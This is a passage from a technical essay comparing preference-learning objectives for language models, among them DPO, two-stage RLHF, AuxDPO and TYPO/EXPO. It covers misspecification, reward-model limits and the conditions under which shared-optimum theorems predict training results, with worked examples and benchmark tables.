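Two-stage RLHF avoids this failure if its reward model learns the rewards 1, 2 and 0 correctly. The second stage then maximizes the average reward under the policy's own probabilities, so the number of comparisons of each kind has no effect. At β = 1, the best θ is about −1.0, with an average reward of 1.42.

AuxDPO tries to reach RLHF's solution without a reward model. Close to the reference model, RLHF's solution depends on the rewards only through the gradient of the average reward. Adding an offset δ(y) to each reward therefore changes nothing if

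E[ δ(y) · ∇log π_ref(y) ] = 0, with y drawn from π_ref.

AuxDPO adds such offsets to the implicit rewards inside the DPO loss and trains them together with the policy. In the example, the three log-probability gradients at θ = 0 are 1, −1 and 0, so the condition requires A and B to have the same offset and leaves C's free. The true rewards (1, 2, 0) are then the sum of (−0.5, 0.5, 0), which the policy can represent at θ = −0.5 and β = 1, and the offsets (1.5, 1.5, 0). This fits all three preferences exactly, whatever the counts. The resulting θ is only halfway to RLHF's true optimum of −1.0 because the theory assumes a large β, which keeps the policy near the reference model.

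For a language model, AuxDPO stores two offsets per preference pair and replaces the condition with a penalty computed on each batch, which weakens the link to the theory. A batch holds a handful of responses, while the largest model tested has 8 billion weights, so the responses' gradients are almost certainly linearly independent. If they are, only offsets of zero satisfy the condition. The implementation avoids that solution by rewarding nonzero offsets, so they probably act more like adjustable margins for each pair than like the corrections in the theory.

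AuxDPO nonetheless did better in the experiments. The table gives the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with ten options each. DPOP is DPO with a penalty for lowering the chosen response's probability.

| Training data | Untrained | DPO | IPO | DPOP | AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 25.4% | 27.1% | 31.7% | 32.6% | 39.3% |
| MMLU-Pro answer pairs | 25.4% | 46.6% | 47.2% | 48.3% | 52.0% |

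AuxDPO also ranked correct or preferred responses above others more often than DPO did in all twelve combinations of three models, two benchmarks and two kinds of training data. The paper reports clear gains when only the last layer or a small adapter was trainable, as expected under misspecification. However, the language-model comparison has no two-stage RLHF baseline, so it doesn't show that AuxDPO moved towards RLHF's solution. AuxDPO also used about 82 GiB of memory on most GPUs, compared with 29 GiB for DPO.

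### Limits on the reward model

Assuming a perfect reward model is optimistic. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares DPO with two-stage RLHF when the reward model or the policy may be too limited. It assumes unlimited data and measures performance by the true reward minus the KL penalty.

| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot |
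|---|---|---|
| Policy can express RLHF's optimum | Equal | DPO at least as good |
| Policy cannot | RLHF at least as good | Depends on the errors; equal if both have equivalent limits |

Reward models are often smaller than the policies they train. Shi and colleagues cite an early RLHF system that paired a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy. When only the policy is limited, online DPO, which trains on fresh samples, can still perform worse than RLHF, even with a sampling scheme designed to imitate RLHF's objective.

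When data is limited, DPO and reward modeling can differ in error even if both models are expressive enough. Shi and colleagues constructed a task in which the reward depends on only k of d features. With n comparisons, DPO's error is at least of order d/n, while a reward model that exploits the sparsity can reach about (k log d)/n. For 10 relevant features out of 10,000, the second figure is about 100 times smaller, ignoring constants.

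*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* calls this work perhaps the closest to its own. However, it objects that the example of a limited policy relies on a symmetric reward, under which DPO never moves away from the reference model. In the three-response example, DPO makes the policy worse.

### Prompts the reference model already handles well

Hu, He and Wipf (2024), in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, question whether the shared optimum is the right target. Their ideal policy π* favors one response over another by the same odds as the raters do. If 73% of raters prefer the first response, π* is 2.7 times as likely to generate it as the second. Under Bradley-Terry, π* is proportional to exp(r), where r is the reward, and does not depend on a reference model.

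One proposed requirement is that a loss leave the policy unchanged on prompts where the reference model already equals π*, and improve it elsewhere. A broad family of losses that includes GPO and f-DPO provably cannot meet this requirement. These losses compare k(u) for the two responses, where u is the ratio of policy to reference probability and k is an increasing function.

An example with two prompts, A and B, each with two possible responses, shows why. On both prompts, 73% of raters prefer the first response. The reference model gives that response a probability of 73% on A and 50% on B. DPO's ideal margin depends only on the raters' preferences, so at β = 1 it is 1 for both prompts. Training raises the probability from 50% to 73% on B, which matches the raters, but from 73% to 88% on A, which overshoots. A larger β reduces both the overshoot on A and the improvement on B.

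The published proof assumes that good and bad prompts have the same ideal margin, which need not hold if raters agree more on some prompts than on others. GPO's condition that ℓ′(0) is negative gives a more general argument. Under this condition, a margin of zero is optimal only when raters are evenly split. The loss therefore favours the majority's choice, but it also changes a reference model that was already right.

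Whether this is a defect depends on the goal. RLHF's optimum moves good prompts in the same way, because RLHF is designed to increase reward, not to match the raters' proportions.

### What happens as β shrinks

A second criterion is that the policy should equal the reference model when regularization is strong and approach π* as the regularization coefficient β falls towards zero. DPO and IPO meet the first condition but not the second, because as β shrinks, their ideal margins grow without limit and the policy puts all its probability on the single best response.

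Hu and colleagues prove that no loss in the family can do better. At any finite ideal margin, the policy's odds are the reference model's odds times a factor, so they depend on the reference model. Only an infinite or zero factor removes that dependence, and it leaves a policy with no variety. With one label per pair, all f-DPO losses fail to interpolate, as DPO does, because giving the rejected response zero probability is optimal at any β.

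π* is a questionable endpoint for a language model. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 strings of 20 tokens, nearly all of them nonsense. A single good answer would need a reward about 230 higher than theirs to be as likely under π* as all of them combined. With a gap of only 10, raters would prefer the good answer 99.995% of the time. The reference model normally excludes these nonsense strings. Hu and colleagues accept that whether reaching π* should be a priority may depend on the application.

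### Constraints and the direction of the divergence

Hu and colleagues also show how limits on training break the equivalence between DPO and RLHF. Suppose each prompt has two responses that are equally likely under the reference model, and β = 1. RLHF then minimizes KL(π_θ ‖ π*), while DPO minimizes KL(π* ‖ π_θ). Both divergences are zero at π*, but they penalize other policies differently.

A network that cannot distinguish two equally common prompts must give the first of two responses the same probability on both. If raters prefer that response 99% of the time on one prompt and 50% on the other, DPO averages the preference probabilities and gives the response a probability of 74.5%. RLHF with the true rewards averages the reward differences, 4.6 and 0, and gives it a probability of 90.9%.

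Early stopping and weight decay restrict the policy too. In a test with three responses, Hu and colleagues added the same penalty on the squared probabilities to both objectives. The two policies were the same without the penalty and differed more as it grew. Part of that difference may reflect scale, since the same penalty is stronger relative to one loss than to the other.

### TYPO and EXPO

The alternative they propose, TYPO (short for "tame your preference optimization"), separates the preferences from the reference model:

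E[ log(1 + π_θ(y_l|x)/π_θ(y_w|x)) ] − λ · E[ log π_θ(y|x) ].

The first term averages the logistic loss on Δ over preference pairs, where Δ is the difference in total log-probability between the two responses, without a reference model. The second term averages over responses sampled from the reference model and equals λ · KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ) plus a constant. If the reference model already equals π*, both terms have their minimum there, so no value of λ moves the policy.

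With only two possible responses, the optimal probability of the first response is a weighted average, (p + λ · π_ref)/(1 + λ), where p is the share of raters who prefer that response and π_ref is its reference probability. At λ = 0.05, this probability stays at 73% for the good prompt above and rises to 72% for the poor one. This result requires many labels per pair. If the dataset records only one vote, for the first response, p becomes 1 and the optimum for the good prompt is 99%. Keeping the good prompt near 73% then depends on the network averaging over similar prompts.

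The follow-up paper *Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) renamed the method EXPO and added a regression version. This version trains the policy's implied preference probability, σ(Δ), towards λ times the reference model's probability plus (1 − λ) times the label. Averaged over many raters, the target is a mixture of the reference model's preferences and the raters'.

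In simulations with three responses, π* assigned them probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. At a coefficient of 10⁻⁵, TYPO converged to those probabilities, while DPO and IPO put all the probability on the first response. In a second simulation with one good and one bad prompt, only TYPO improved the bad prompt while keeping the good one nearly unchanged.

Hu and colleagues then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on the helpful and harmless dialogues. With GPT-4 as judge, both EXPO versions had higher win rates than DPO and IPO. But win rates don't measure whether a model preserved its good answers. Tuning could also account for some of the difference, because Hu and colleagues list only one coefficient per method for the 2024 experiments.

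### When a shared-optimum theorem applies

Rafailov and colleagues and Tang and colleagues do not appear to have published replies to either critique. Tang and colleagues had already warned that GPO's Theorem 1 covers only global minimizers. For a theorem of this kind to predict the result of a training run, four conditions have to hold at least approximately:

- The policy can express the optimum. One check is to duplicate some of the pairs and retrain. If the policy can match every preference, the duplicates leave the minimizer unchanged, so a large change suggests misspecification or a failure of another condition.
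- The pairs cover and connect the responses that the policy might write. Otherwise, many policies minimize the loss, and they can differ on everything outside the dataset. Comparing samples from the trained policy with the dataset's responses shows how far it has moved beyond them.
- The loss has a finite minimizer on the actual labels. The logistic loss has none on an isolated pair whose labels all agree. Several independent raters, smoothed labels or numerical targets can supply one, although smoothing and new targets also change the optimum.
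- Training reaches that minimizer. Margins should stop changing when training continues, and runs from different starting points should agree. The Gaussian-mixture example shows that descent can get stuck even when the best solution is known.

A typical DPO run makes one to three passes over pairs with a single label each. The loss has no finite minimizer unless conflicting labels on similar prompts create one. Without a minimizer, the trained policy depends on the gradient weights, the optimizer and the number of steps.
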